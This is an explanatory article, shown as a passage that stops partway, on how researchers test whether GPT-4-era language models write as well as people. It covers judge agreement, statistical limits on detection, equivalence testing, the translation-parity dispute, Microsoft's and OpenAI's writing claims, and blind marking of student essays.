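# Can language models of the GPT-4 era write as well as people? The claim and the tests of it

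## What it means to say a model writes as well as a person

The claim is that a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word, can write text that readers cannot tell from a person's and that is sometimes better. Researchers at Microsoft made this claim in March 2023 about GPT-4, a model from the American company OpenAI, and others have since made it about particular kinds of writing. Whether readers can tell the model's text from a person's and whether it is better are separate questions, and evidence on one may not settle the other.

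The claim that readers cannot tell a model's writing from a person's calls for a discrimination test, in which judges read a text and say whether a person or a model wrote it. The claim that a model's writing is better calls for a preference test, in which judges rate texts or pick the better of two without being asked who wrote them. A text can pass either test and fail the other, so a result on one doesn't establish a result on the other. Most readers will recognize a fourteen-year-old's short story, full of spelling mistakes and private jokes, as a person's work, but most will prefer to read something else. A tidy, slightly over-explained story from a model may win a preference test even if every judge can tell that a model wrote it.

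In the everyday sense, a model writes "as well as" a person if a preference test between their writing ends in a tie, which is the hardest of these results to establish.

### What a tester has to decide

An essay or a poem can't be marked against an answer key, because two good responses to the same prompt may have almost no words in common. Translation has the same problem, even though the source text fixes the meaning. Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, pointed out that one sentence can have several quite different correct translations, so measuring closeness to a reference version is nearly useless for scoring good translations. Testers therefore have to rely on people's judgement, and they can change the result a lot by choosing who judges, what the judges read and how much of it.

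Whether a model writes as well as a person depends on which people it is compared with. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, compared GPT-3, a predecessor of GPT-4, with stories taken from a Reddit writing forum without filtering for quality, so a tie would show only that GPT-3 matched people who post there. Helm, Priebe and Yang (2023), in *A Statistical Turing Test for Generative Models*, define a model as undetectable only relative to a stated context, which includes the kind of text, the particular human writers, the odds that a given text comes from the machine and the detection methods being tested. A model that is undetectable in one context can therefore be easy to spot when the human writers change.

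The choice of judges matters at least as much. Clark and colleagues paid 780 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to read five passages each. These judges had no particular training in writing or criticism. They correctly identified whether a person or a machine had written a passage 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time when it was GPT-3, which is about chance. The reasons they gave weaken this result as evidence that GPT-3 writes well. They commented on form nearly twice as often as on content, and most of all on spelling, grammar and punctuation, where GPT-3 rarely slipped. One wrote that "Usually AI has terrible grammer". Judges also disagreed about what the same feature of a text showed, with some taking it as proof of a human author and others as proof of a machine. Short training with worked examples raised accuracy to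 55% at best.

Expert readers, such as critics, teachers or people with a degree in creative writing, can judge text differently from crowd workers. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites studies that needed English teachers or judges trained in person to tell human from machine text. It also cites a count in which 39% of papers used one to five evaluators. Five experts may be more useful than five hundred hurried crowd workers, but their judgments still reflect the taste of only five people. Readers of this literature often cannot check who the judges were or what they did. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) reviewed 45 papers on stories, poems and similar text and found that the vast majority left out crucial details of their crowd-work tasks.

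Clark and colleagues cut every passage at the end of the sentence in which it reached 100 words. Passages that short leave little room for contradictions, forgotten characters or a plot that drags, so they test little beyond style. The number of texts also matters, because a reader who sees only one story from a model cannot notice whether the next nine have the same ending.

Someone also has to choose which outputs the judges see. In *Creating a digital poet*, Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026) spent seven months coaching GPT-4 to write Hebrew poems, using workshop-style criticism and revision. For their discrimination test, they had it write 30 poems and used 18, chosen partly to reduce near-duplicates. That is reasonable for testing whether GPT-4 and a careful editor can produce a convincing set of poems, but a test of what GPT-4 does by itself would need to include the near-duplicates.

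How much selection helps is not settled. Köbis and Mossink (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, found that readers could not tell GPT-2's poems from human ones when a person had picked the best of them. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a study of Czech poetry, describes the differences between the picked and unpicked poems in that study as small. But it also reports a haiku experiment in which machine poems with some human intervention got higher ratings for beauty than either unaided machine poems or human ones.

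Finally, a judgement is blind if the judge does not know who or what wrote the text. Without blinding, a rating mixes the judge's opinion of the story with their opinion of machines that write stories. Discrimination tests need some secrecy too. Tohar and colleagues gave each reader three human and three machine poems but did not tell them the split, because a reader who knew it could have worked out the last answers by elimination.

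### Agreement between judges

With no answer key, the main check on a panel is whether its members agree with one another. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people who choose between two texts by tossing coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If P(A) is the share of cases in which the judges agree and P(E) the share in which they would agree by chance, then

kappa = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)).

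If two judges agree on 60% of pairs and chance alone would give 50%, their kappa is 0.10/0.50, or 0.2. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, a related measure was between 0.00 and 0.05 for the GPT-3 passages.

Low agreement between judges matters because it can mean that some of them are guessing, which pushes results towards a tie. Suppose attentive judges would prefer the human text 80% of the time, but the actual judges guess in half the cases. The human text then wins only 65% of the time, which is easy to mistake for no preference when the panel is small. Agreement is also low when half the panel loves a model's prose and half hates it. That panel splits evenly too, although every member sees a large difference. To tell these cases apart, a tester needs the same judges to read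 many pairs, so that each judge's consistency can be checked. Few studies with five texts per person can do this.

### How well could the best judge do?

In a discrimination test where a coin toss decides whether a judge gets a human text or a model's text, there is a limit to how accurately any judge can tell them apart. Human writers and the model each produce any possible text with some probability, and the limit depends on how far apart these two probability distributions are. The total variation distance, or TV, measures this as half the sum, over all possible texts, of the absolute difference between the two probabilities. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

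Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, goes through the standard argument. The best conceivable judge knows both lotteries exactly and always names the source that was more likely to produce the text in hand. That judge errs only when the less likely source produced it. Adding up those errors over all texts gives (1 − TV)/2, and so

best possible accuracy = 1/2 + TV/2.

Suppose only three stories exist. People write them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and the model writes them 40%, 30% and 30% of the time. The gaps are 10, 0 and 10 points, so TV is half their sum, 0.10, and the ceiling on a judge's accuracy is 55%. The best judge answers "person" for story one and "model" for story three, and guesses on story two. No judge can do better, because the texts hold no further information about their source.

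Real readers score below the ceiling, usually by an unknown amount. If they score 55%, TV must be at least 0.10, but a score of 50% is compatible with any TV. As Schnell argues, there is also no single distribution of human writing. A schoolchild in an exam and a novelist on a fifteenth draft write from different distributions, so "indistinguishable from human writing" has no definite meaning until someone says which humans.

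A ceiling of 55%, which is close to chance, applies only to judging a single text. Suppose a judge reads 101 texts, all from the same source, and goes with the majority of the single verdicts. If the judge is right on 55% of single texts from either source, and the errors are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 11 texts the figure is 63%, and with 1,001 it is about 99.9%. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, prove more generally that if the two distributions differ at all, the TV between batches of independent texts approaches 1 as the batches grow. The number of texts needed grows with 1/TV², where TV is the distance for single texts, so halving that distance means reading four times as many texts. A model can therefore pass with a reader who sees one poem but fail with an editor who sees a hundred submissions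 from it.

The example requires that a judge's errors be independent and that the judge be right 55% of the time on each kind of text. Errors are not independent if a judge wrongly believes, say, that machines never make jokes, and applies that belief to every funny text in the stack. Accuracy can also differ between the two kinds of text. Clark and colleagues' judges answered "human" about two thirds of the time whatever they read. A judge who says "human" to 80% of human texts and 70% of machine texts still has an overall accuracy of 55%, but a simple majority over 101 texts would call nearly every stack human. The judge's verdicts can still be used to tell the stacks apart, but only by someone who knows the judge's habits and sets the threshold at around 76 "human" verdicts instead of 51.

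People are also poor at noticing what is missing from a set of texts. In *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) took a system that writes news headlines and set it to favour its most probable wordings, which makes output safer and more repetitive. Twenty crowd workers rated how typical each headline was. A classifier that used only those ratings to judge whether a person or the system had written a headline was wrong 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers added the probability that the system gave to each headline, the error fell to 13%. The system's headlines looked fine to people one at a time, but as a set they covered only a small part of the range that human editors write. Helm and colleagues found a related pattern for GPT-4, in which software could distinguish the model's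 text from human text in bulk but not reliably piece by piece.

### Why a tie is hard to prove

Preference tests often report "no significant difference" between human and machine. This means only that the data did not rule out equality. Weak data may also fail to rule out a large difference, so the result does not show that the two were equal, though people read it that way.

Suppose ten judges rate a human story on a ten-point scale, ten others rate a model's story, and the two averages are identical. If the ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true difference extends 2.1 × 2 × √(1/10 + 1/10), or about 1.9 points, either side of zero. The study would report no significant difference, even though the human story might be nearly two points better, which can be the gap between a decent story and a memorable one. If "no significant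 difference" counts as writing as well as a person, a model that writes worse is more likely to pass when the study has fewer judges.

Tohar and colleagues headed their result on Hebrew poems with the word "indistinguishable". Their 50 readers, all students or graduates in the humanities, judged six poems each and averaged 51% accuracy, with a 95% interval from 44.8% to 57.2%. That interval is compatible with guessing, but also with 55% accuracy, at which a judge given 101 poems from one source would identify the source five times out of six. They add that the test does not establish equal literary value, which no discrimination test could do.

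An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. Before collecting any data, the researcher sets a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, such as half a point out of ten. The test assumes that the true difference is larger than this, and the researcher may declare equivalence only if the data rule out the model being either worse or better by more than the margin. At the usual 5% level, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval lies wholly inside the margin. The ten-judge study fails badly. With the same spread of ratings, a study needs about 275 ratings per group for an 80% chance of passing, even if the two stories really are equally good. The poems also fail if the margin is five percentage points of accuracy either side of 50%.

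The choice of margin is a judgement, and a generous margin can make almost anything count as equivalent. But researchers have to state the margin in advance, where others can object to it.

### A precedent from translation

Machine translation researchers had this argument five years before GPT-4. In March 2018 Hassan and colleagues, all at Microsoft, announced that their system had reached "human parity" in translating news from Chinese to English. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the quality scores of human and machine translations. Bilingual crowd workers saw one source sentence and one translation at a time and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how well the translation conveyed the meaning. The top-ranked version of the system averaged 69.0 and the human translations 68.5.

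For those judges, on those sentences, the tie was probably real. Each system had at least 1,827 ratings, and if they are treated as independent, the interval leaves room for a human advantage of only about a twentieth of a standard deviation. The weakness was in the choices behind the test, such as which human translations to compare against. A different set of human translations of the same articles, the official reference from a translation competition, scored only 62.1, so the machine had tied with one group of humans and clearly beaten another.

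Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found that half of the Chinese sentences were originally written in English. Translators had put them into Chinese for the competition, and the machine was translating them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler. When Toral and colleagues reanalysed Microsoft's own ratings using only the sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translations scored significantly higher than the machine's.

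Toral and colleagues also ran a new comparison with two professional translators and three bilingual researchers who had no translation training, showing them the sentences in order with neighbouring sentences in view. The professionals favoured the human version by a wide margin, and the untrained group by a smaller one that was not significant. Agreement was higher between the professionals (kappa 0.254) than among the others (0.130), but both figures are low and the panel had only five people. The professionals preferred the human translations even though these contained grammatical errors and mistranslations, which Toral and colleagues suspected came from inexperienced translators or lightly corrected machine output.

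*Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) compared judgements of single sentences with judgements of whole articles. All the articles were originally written in Chinese, and professional translators chose the better of two English versions, one human and one machine. When asked which version was truer to the source, they had no significant preference on single sentences, choosing the human version in 86 of 189 judgements, excluding ties. On whole articles they chose it in 104 of 178, a significant preference. When they judged the English without seeing the Chinese, they preferred the human version for both sentences (106 to 66) and articles (99 to 44). Agreement among the translators was low here too, with kappa between 0.13 and 0.32.

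The dispute came back with later systems, as the title of *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) indicates. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) offered guidance for future tests. The 2018 system translated one sentence at a time, a limit that current language models do not share. Anyone who also read one sentence at a time could easily miss its errors. In one six-sentence article about a phone app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move".

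## The 2023 claim about GPT-4

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) argued that the model was an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can do anything the human brain can do. The researchers worked at Microsoft and had used GPT-4 for months before the public could. They praised its writing, but as a small part of a larger claim. The abstract described its performance as "strikingly close to human-level" on tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine, law and other fields. Microsoft had a financial interest in the model's success, since it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

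Sébastien Bubeck, the lead author, ran the Machine Learning Foundations group at Microsoft Research. In an interview for Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023), his colleague Ashley Llorens asked him for an example of GPT-4 doing better than people. Bubeck named coding first, then data analysis, then writing. He said that he and his co-authors had often asked GPT-4 to rewrite parts of their own text, that it had made them more lyrical and poetic, and that it could write in any style they asked for. To his "novice eyes" the writing was "at the level of some of the best authors out there".

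The researchers also set GPT-4 some odd writing tasks. Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a reprint of a New York Times article, lists a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, a Socratic dialogue on the misuse of language models, and a letter to Gandhi's wife, in his voice, supporting an electron for US president. The results show that GPT-4 could follow several strange instructions at once and stay fluent. They are weaker evidence that it wrote well, because a task like the electron letter has no great examples to compare the result with. Peter Lee, a co-author who led research at Microsoft, sounded less impressed by the prose than Bubeck did. He told the New York Times that people are amazed by the text GPT-4 generates, but that it is "way better" at analysing and judging text than at generating it.

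### The case against benchmarks

For decades, AI researchers had measured progress by scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Bubeck gave three main reasons for setting benchmarks aside.

GPT-4 might have been trained on the test data. OpenAI had not disclosed its training text, so any published test could have been in it, answers included. Bubeck's example was Big Bench, a suite of tests from Google. Google had put an identifying code in the files to guard against this, but GPT-4 could reproduce the code.

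The tests were also too easy. GPT-4 passed medical licensing and bar exams comfortably, and it outscored every human user on a site with mock Amazon job interviews. Bubeck said it would be misleading to conclude from the interview result that Amazon could hire GPT-4 as an engineer, because interviews designed for people don't test many abilities that human candidates are assumed to have, such as remembering tomorrow what happened today.

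His third reason is the most relevant to writing. Suppose a benchmark asks for a positive film review and scores the answer by how closely it matches a review that a person wrote. A model that writes something different loses points, even if its review is better.

Bubeck was right about this, and specialists already knew it, as they did for translation. *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021) makes the same point about stories, blogs and dialogue, but concludes that researchers need more careful human judgement. A rating does not show why a judge gave it or which part of the text was at fault, so the paper proposes a framework in which judges mark the faulty passages and name the kind of error.

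None of the three problems rules out a blind preference test. New prompts solve the problem of leaked test data, at least for the questions themselves. If the tasks are too easy, a tester can choose better comparison writers. For the film review, the tester need only ask a reader which of two reviews is better. Microsoft could have paid fifty critics to write short reviews from the same notes it gave GPT-4, and shown the pairs to readers who did not know that a model was involved. That would have cost very little compared with a $13 billion investment, and it would have answered Bubeck's question in the interview of whether a review that differs from the human one is better or worse.

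At least one other group that month worried about judges who knew the source. *Artificial muses* (2023) compared chatbots with people on a standard creativity test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, such as a fork or a tyre. The researchers added GPT-4 late, because it came out after they had finished their analyses. They report that they did not let people rate its answers, because the raters would probably have known that the answers were not human. Instead they used an automatic scorer, which ranked GPT-4 first among the chatbots on every object except the ball. On average, about nine people per object still scored higher than GPT-4. An automatic scorer can also be biased, and listing uses for a fork is very different from writing a short story. Still, these researchers treated a judge's knowledge of the source as a reason not to use human ratings, whereas the Microsoft team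 knew throughout that it was judging GPT-4's work.

### What the judges knew and chose

Bubeck knew that GPT-4 had written every text he was judging, and he was already impressed with it. He told Llorens that his "awestruck" moment came one night when GPT-4, at his request, drew a recognizable unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams in mathematical papers. He felt lucky to be among the first people to use such a system. None of this was dishonest, and he acknowledged his lack of literary expertise. But a reader who is already impressed will probably forgive a weak sentence from GPT-4 more easily than one from a stranger, which is the kind of effect that label experiments are designed to measure.

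The researchers also chose the prompts. *Microsoft research paper claims sparks of artificial*, an independent review, describes their method as largely "look at all these tasks GPT-4 did well on". The reviewer was puzzled that the rhyming proof impressed them so much. The proof that there are infinitely many primes is over two thousand years old and must appear many times in the training data, so GPT-4 only had to make it rhyme. The reviewer thought it would have been harder to get GPT-4 to write a poem that did *not* rhyme.

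The rewriting example also compared GPT-4 only with the researchers who wrote a computer science paper. Being "more lyrical than our draft" is weak evidence for a claim about "some of the best authors out there", and most readers don't want a 155-page technical report to be more lyrical. Rewriting is also only part of writing. The researchers had already decided what to say and in what order, and GPT-4 changed the style, whereas a novelist has to invent the material and keep control of it for three hundred pages.

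Bubeck himself doubted that GPT-4 could do that second part. In the same interview he called its inability to plan ahead a very serious limitation, and said that once it had made a mistake it would go on making more to justify the first. His examples were arithmetic, but the paper also includes a failed poem, whose last sentence had to repeat the words of the first in reverse order and still be grammatical. This is difficult for a program that writes the first sentence before working out the last. A paragraph of pastiche needs very little planning, so GPT-4 could look superb at that length and still be unable to write a good novel.

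Later in the interview Bubeck proposed studying how intelligence emerges in neural networks the way physicists study nature, through small controlled experiments. He compared large models to a waterfall, and said nobody could work out the phases of water by staring at one. This is good advice for judging prose too, but his own verdict on GPT-4's writing came from observation without controlled experiments.

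### Critics and replies

Most critics criticized the claim about general intelligence and hardly mentioned the prose. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, told Wired that the paper "shows some interesting phenomena and then makes some really over-the-top claims". Ringer also warned that advertising a system as highly intelligent encourages people to trust it even when it is deeply flawed (Siebel School, *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage*, 2023). Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told The New York Times that big companies were using the research paper format for PR pitches. He pointed out that the paper's introduction calls its approach subjective and informal and concedes that it may not meet the standards of scientific evaluation.

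The scientist and author Gary Marcus, in *Pride goes before destruction, a haughty spirit before a fall*, called the paper a press release "masquerading as science". His main complaint was that outsiders could not examine the training data, so they could not tell whether GPT-4 had worked something out or seen it before. This matters less for writing than for reasoning, because a reader can prefer one story to another without knowing how either came about. It still matters somewhat, because if the most striking phrase in a passage comes from a published novel, a reader who has not read the novel will credit the model instead of the novelist.

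Outsiders could not rerun the experiments because the researchers had used an early GPT-4, before OpenAI trained it further to avoid hate speech, misinformation and other unwanted output. Microsoft said that the public version was less powerful. Stories from the public version, good or bad, therefore can't confirm or refute what Bubeck reported. The later blind tests of GPT-4's fiction all have this limitation, but they can show how well the GPT-4 that people actually used could write, which is more useful to know.

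In the article that Khaleej Times reprinted, Bubeck and Lee replied that they had not known what to call the model's behaviour and had picked the phrase "Sparks of AGI" hoping to interest other researchers. That is a fair defence of the title, which did provoke debate. It is a weaker defence of Bubeck's remark about the best authors, because other researchers could not test the model he was praising.

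### A claim that a computer can check

Llorens asked Bubeck what would happen once the hard tests became too easy. Bubeck answered that GPT-4 could not yet discover anything new, such as a proof of a theorem that no one knew how to prove, and that when a model did, there would be "just no ambiguity". He then imagined a successor, GPT-5, proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof might be written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and perhaps no one would understand it. He supposed that the hypothesis would then be proved, but wondered whether this was what people had wanted.

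This happened with a different model on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had made with Claude, the company's language model. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) puts its length at 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written by hand. The proof took months of expert-guided work, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), and it came without a readable paper.

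Other people had confirmed the proof by the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks:

- Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
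- Several separate programs, written in different languages, checked the logic.

The last check needs more than one program because a checker can have bugs. Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that a bug in one program will hopefully be absent from the next. This was a concern because AI models had become very good at finding such bugs that year.

None of Bubeck's three objections to benchmarks applies here. The training data could not have contained the answer, because nobody had it. Mathematicians had failed to solve the problem for 167 years, so it was not too easy. The checkers did not compare the proof with a reference and would have accepted any valid argument, however strange.

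The doubts about informal judgement mostly go away too. Everyone knew a model had done much of the work, and Anthropic employs Alpöge, but neither fact affects the checking programs' results. Selection isn't a problem either, because the proof would still be valid if Claude had produced a thousand failed attempts, whereas picking the best of a thousand stories changes what the test measures. Only the first step still needed human judgement, deciding whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, and experts had settled that before Alpöge released anything.

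Nobody can do the same for an essay or a story. The claim "This story is moving" can't be stated formally and put in a library, and two careful readers may disagree about it even though both have read the story correctly.

Mathematicians have the same difficulty judging whether a proof is well written. Alpöge tried to produce a version of the proof in ordinary prose. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that it reached more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, expects people to need years to distil the ideas. Lean could certify within a day that the argument was correct, but a person still had to read the prose version to find out that it was very badly written.

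### One story from OpenAI

Two years after the Microsoft paper, OpenAI made a similar claim about fiction, and this time it published the text. On 11 March 2025 Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced on X that OpenAI had trained a new model that was "good at creative writing". He said he had not been "really struck by something written by AI" before (quoted on the storytelling podcast Project Narrative, 2025). Below the announcement he posted his prompt, "Please write a metafictional literary short story about AI and grief", and the resulting story of about 1,200 words. Metafiction is fiction that draws attention to being fiction. The story's narrator is an AI, which describes a woman called Mila who talks to it after a loss. The narrator also reflects on what it cannot feel or remember.

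Publishing the story was an improvement, because anyone could now read what had impressed Altman. Little else had changed since 2023. An interested party had picked the prompt and the story, outsiders could not use the model, and every reader knew a model had written the story. Altman posted only one story, with no human stories for comparison.

Novelists disagreed sharply about the story. Jeanette Winterson called it "beautiful and moving" in The Guardian. Ingram, who also liked it, quotes her in *Can OpenAI do creative writing?* as admiring its "understanding of its lack of understanding". Dave Eggers called it "pastiche garbage that would fool only the most gullible", according to Sherrer's *Should AI Write Fiction?* (2025). The Express Tribune's *Will AI conquer literature?* (2025) summarizes what several others told The Guardian. Kamila Shamsie said that if a master's student had handed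 it in, she would never have suspected AI and would have been excited about the writer. Nick Harkaway found an "elegant emptiness". Tracy Chevalier blamed the prompt, since a request for metafiction about AI invites navel-gazing. Among the critics, Santiago Cortes, in *Sam Altman's AI Short Story, Reviewed*, thought the most real thing about the story was how desperate it was to be liked.

David Baddiel thought the story clever but said that much of it was sound without sense, and gave the phrase "democracy of ghosts" as an example. The phrase appears in Vladimir Nabokov's 1957 novel *Pnin*. Nobody can tell from the story whether the model reproduced the phrase from training data or arrived at it independently, so a reader who admires it may be admiring Nabokov's writing, which is Marcus's worry about training data.

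The most useful response came from the novelist Lincoln Michel, who read the story as he would a student's. In Counter Craft's *MFA vs. LLM*, he concedes that he would not necessarily have recognized it as a model's work, which is close to what Shamsie said. His opinion of its quality is the opposite of hers: "It is not good." Neither took a discrimination test, since both already knew that a model had written the story. But their comments show that two expert readers can agree that a text could pass for human and still disagree about whether it is good.

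Michel also gives reasons that other people can check by reading the story. Near the end, the narrator reveals as a twist that someone typed a prompt asking for this story, but the first sentence has already said so. One passage describes the story in terms of carpentry, tailoring and magic spells within a few lines. How much these points matter is a question of taste, and a reader who loves the rhythm of the sentences may not care.

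He also thought the prompt favored the model. A reader who expects metafiction narrated by an AI will forgive a robotic voice and won't miss the scenes and conversations that models of the time handled badly. An Irish Times opinion piece, *OpenAI's short story about grief has critics in floods of tears* (2025), argues against judging the story as if it had appeared in The Stinging Fly, a literary magazine, and says that AI stories call for a new kind of reading. That may be a good way to enjoy them, but it doesn't test whether the model writes as well as people do.

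Michel suspected that nobody would have paid attention to the story if it had appeared in a literary magazine under a human pen name. OpenAI could have tested this before Altman posted the story by asking a magazine's editors to read it, unlabelled, among fifty ordinary submissions.

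## Student essays and university exams

Schools and universities already do most of what a blind test requires. Markers read unsigned answers to the same question and give each one a number. They also have a marking scheme, a written list of what earns marks, which nobody has for short stories. An exam answer on how people came to understand electricity should cover certain discoveries, get them right and put them in a sensible order. Two markers can check this even if they would disagree about a novel, whose writer may have left out the most important event on purpose. But a scheme measures only whether a text completes a set task, so an essay can earn full marks even if nobody would choose to read it.

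### Essays from a practice forum

*A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays* (Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues, 2023) used 90 topics from Essay Forum, a website where high-school students post English essays for feedback. One topic was whether schools should teach students to cooperate or to compete. For each topic, the study compared one student essay with two from ChatGPT, one written by GPT-4 and one by its predecessor, GPT-3.5. The ChatGPT essays came from a one-line prompt that asked for about 200 words.

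The judges were 111 teachers from German secondary schools. Nearly all of them read six essays, and they did not know who or what had written each one. They gave 658 ratings, scoring essays from 0 to 6 on seven criteria based on guidelines from the education ministry of Lower Saxony.

| Criterion | Students | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic and completeness | 3.58 | 4.24 | 4.54 |
| Logic and composition | 3.64 | 4.29 | 4.64 |
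| Expressiveness and comprehensiveness | 3.42 | 3.90 | 4.23 |
| Language mastery | 3.90 | 5.03 | 5.25 |
| Complexity | 3.72 | 4.20 | 4.60 |
| Vocabulary and text linking | 3.78 | 4.41 | 4.81 |
| Language constructs | 3.80 | 4.47 | 4.73 |
| Overall | 3.69 | 4.36 | 4.68 |

Students came last on every criterion, and GPT-4 beat them by about a point overall. Its essays were also shorter, averaging 254 words against the students' 339. Its lead over GPT-3.5 was smaller and statistically significant on only three criteria.

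The comparison writers had an obvious disadvantage because none of them was a native speaker of English. They had also posted their essays to a practice forum, where writers have less reason to polish their work than when it is graded. Herbold and colleagues reply that the writers had revised their essays with help from native speakers, and that the essays were probably above average for non-native writers. They accept that native speakers might have scored better on language, and that people with university degrees would probably have narrowed the gap.

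GPT-4's lead is almost as large without the last four criteria, which are about language. The average gap is 0.92 points on the first three criteria and 0.99 on all seven. Some of the 0.92 may still come from language, since a teacher annoyed by the grammar may also mark down the argument, and a student writing in a second language may leave out a point that is too hard to express. But the result is good evidence that GPT-4 could write a better short school essay than these students.

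The essay scores are weaker evidence about good prose in general, because the marking scheme rewards complexity. GPT-4 used many more nouns made from verbs, such as "implementation", than the students did, and essays with more of them tended to get slightly higher complexity scores. Many editors would cut those nouns. Every ChatGPT essay also began its final section with "In conclusion", which would be tiresome only to someone reading many of the essays.

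The teachers were not told who or what had written each essay, but they had signed up for a training session on ChatGPT. Before rating anything, they heard a 45-minute introduction to it and an explanation of where the essays came from. Any teacher who recognized ChatGPT's style could have let that raise or lower the scores.

### How far a marking scheme makes markers agree

Herbold and colleagues measured agreement with Cronbach's alpha, which shows how consistent several ratings of the same texts are and has a maximum of 1. It ranged from 0.89 to 0.97, depending on the criterion. For each criterion, the published value is the same for students, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it was presumably calculated from all the essays together. If so, some of the agreement comes from raters agreeing that the students' essays were worse.

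A study at Durham University in England found almost no agreement among its markers, even though they knew the course and used its marking criteria. The study, *Evaluating AI and human authorship quality in academic writing through physics essays* (Yeadon, Agra and colleagues, 2024), used 30 student submissions from a module on the history and philosophy of physics. Each contained five essays of up to 300 words, on questions such as whether there was a scientific revolution in seventeenth-century Europe. The students had written them before ChatGPT became widely used, and most of the students were probably native English speakers. The researchers added 30 submissions by GPT-4, and five markers graded all 60 out of 100 without knowing who or what had written them.

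The students averaged 66.9 and GPT-4 averaged 65.7, both in the upper second class, the second-highest class of a British degree. The difference was not significant (p = 0.107). This result is stronger than many reports of "no significant difference" because it is based on 300 marks. If the marks are treated as independent, the 90% confidence interval for the students' advantage runs from about 0 to 2.3 points. The result would pass an equivalence test with a margin of five points, the smallest step on the marking scale, although the researchers did not set a margin in advance.

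The markers could hardly tell a better submission from a worse one. Alpha, a measure of the marks' reliability, is only about 0.24 when calculated from the published results. The strictest marker averaged 62 and the most generous 73, a gap about ten times as large as the students' lead of about one mark over GPT-4. That lead may still be real, since all five markers gave the students a slightly higher average.

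The submissions may all have been about equally good, as the tie suggests, which would have left the markers few differences in quality to agree on. But the markers may instead have valued different things, in which case the tie is only weak evidence of equal quality.

A marking scheme helps much more when a question has a right answer. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had three people mark answers to 1,151 physics questions from school exams and textbooks, most of them worth one or two marks. All three gave the same mark 77% of the time. On the Durham essays, two markers differed by an average of 6.8 marks, and the correlation between their rankings was 0.05. So essays are easier to mark than fiction mainly where markers can check the facts and whether the essay answers a set question. Once every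 writer has covered the material, markers have to judge style and argument, much as they would with a story.

The researchers also helped GPT-4 with the material by rewording each question ten times and adding ideas from the syllabus. One prompt on quantum mechanics, for example, included the name of a particular theory. The students' marks depended partly on choosing what to discuss. However, nobody edited GPT-4's output, and one submission included a list-style answer with stray formatting symbols, which a cheating student would probably have removed.

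### Markers who did not know about the test

The Durham markers knew that some of the work might be by AI. After marking each submission, they guessed who had written it, and were right between 57% and 68% of the time. Submissions they thought were by AI tended to have lower marks (a correlation of −0.40 overall and −0.68 for one marker). A rough calculation from these figures suggests that suspicion could have lost GPT-4 about one mark, which is the whole gap. But the markers guessed after marking, so they may instead have decided that weak essays were probably by AI.

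Markers who know that half the scripts may be by AI will look for clues, and may treat an odd phrase as evidence when they would normally not notice it. An unannounced test avoids much of this problem, because the markers believe that students wrote every script and mark them as usual.

*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test, run at the University of Reading in the summer of 2023. The researchers invented 33 psychology students, gave them university accounts and submitted GPT-4's answers to real exams that students took at home. Some exams asked for four answers of up to 200 words, and others for one essay of 1,500 words. The researchers did not improve the answers or discard bad ones, but they removed reference lists, which the exams did not require, and joined two or three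 outputs to make each long essay. The markers, who included academic staff and doctoral students, learned about the study only afterwards.

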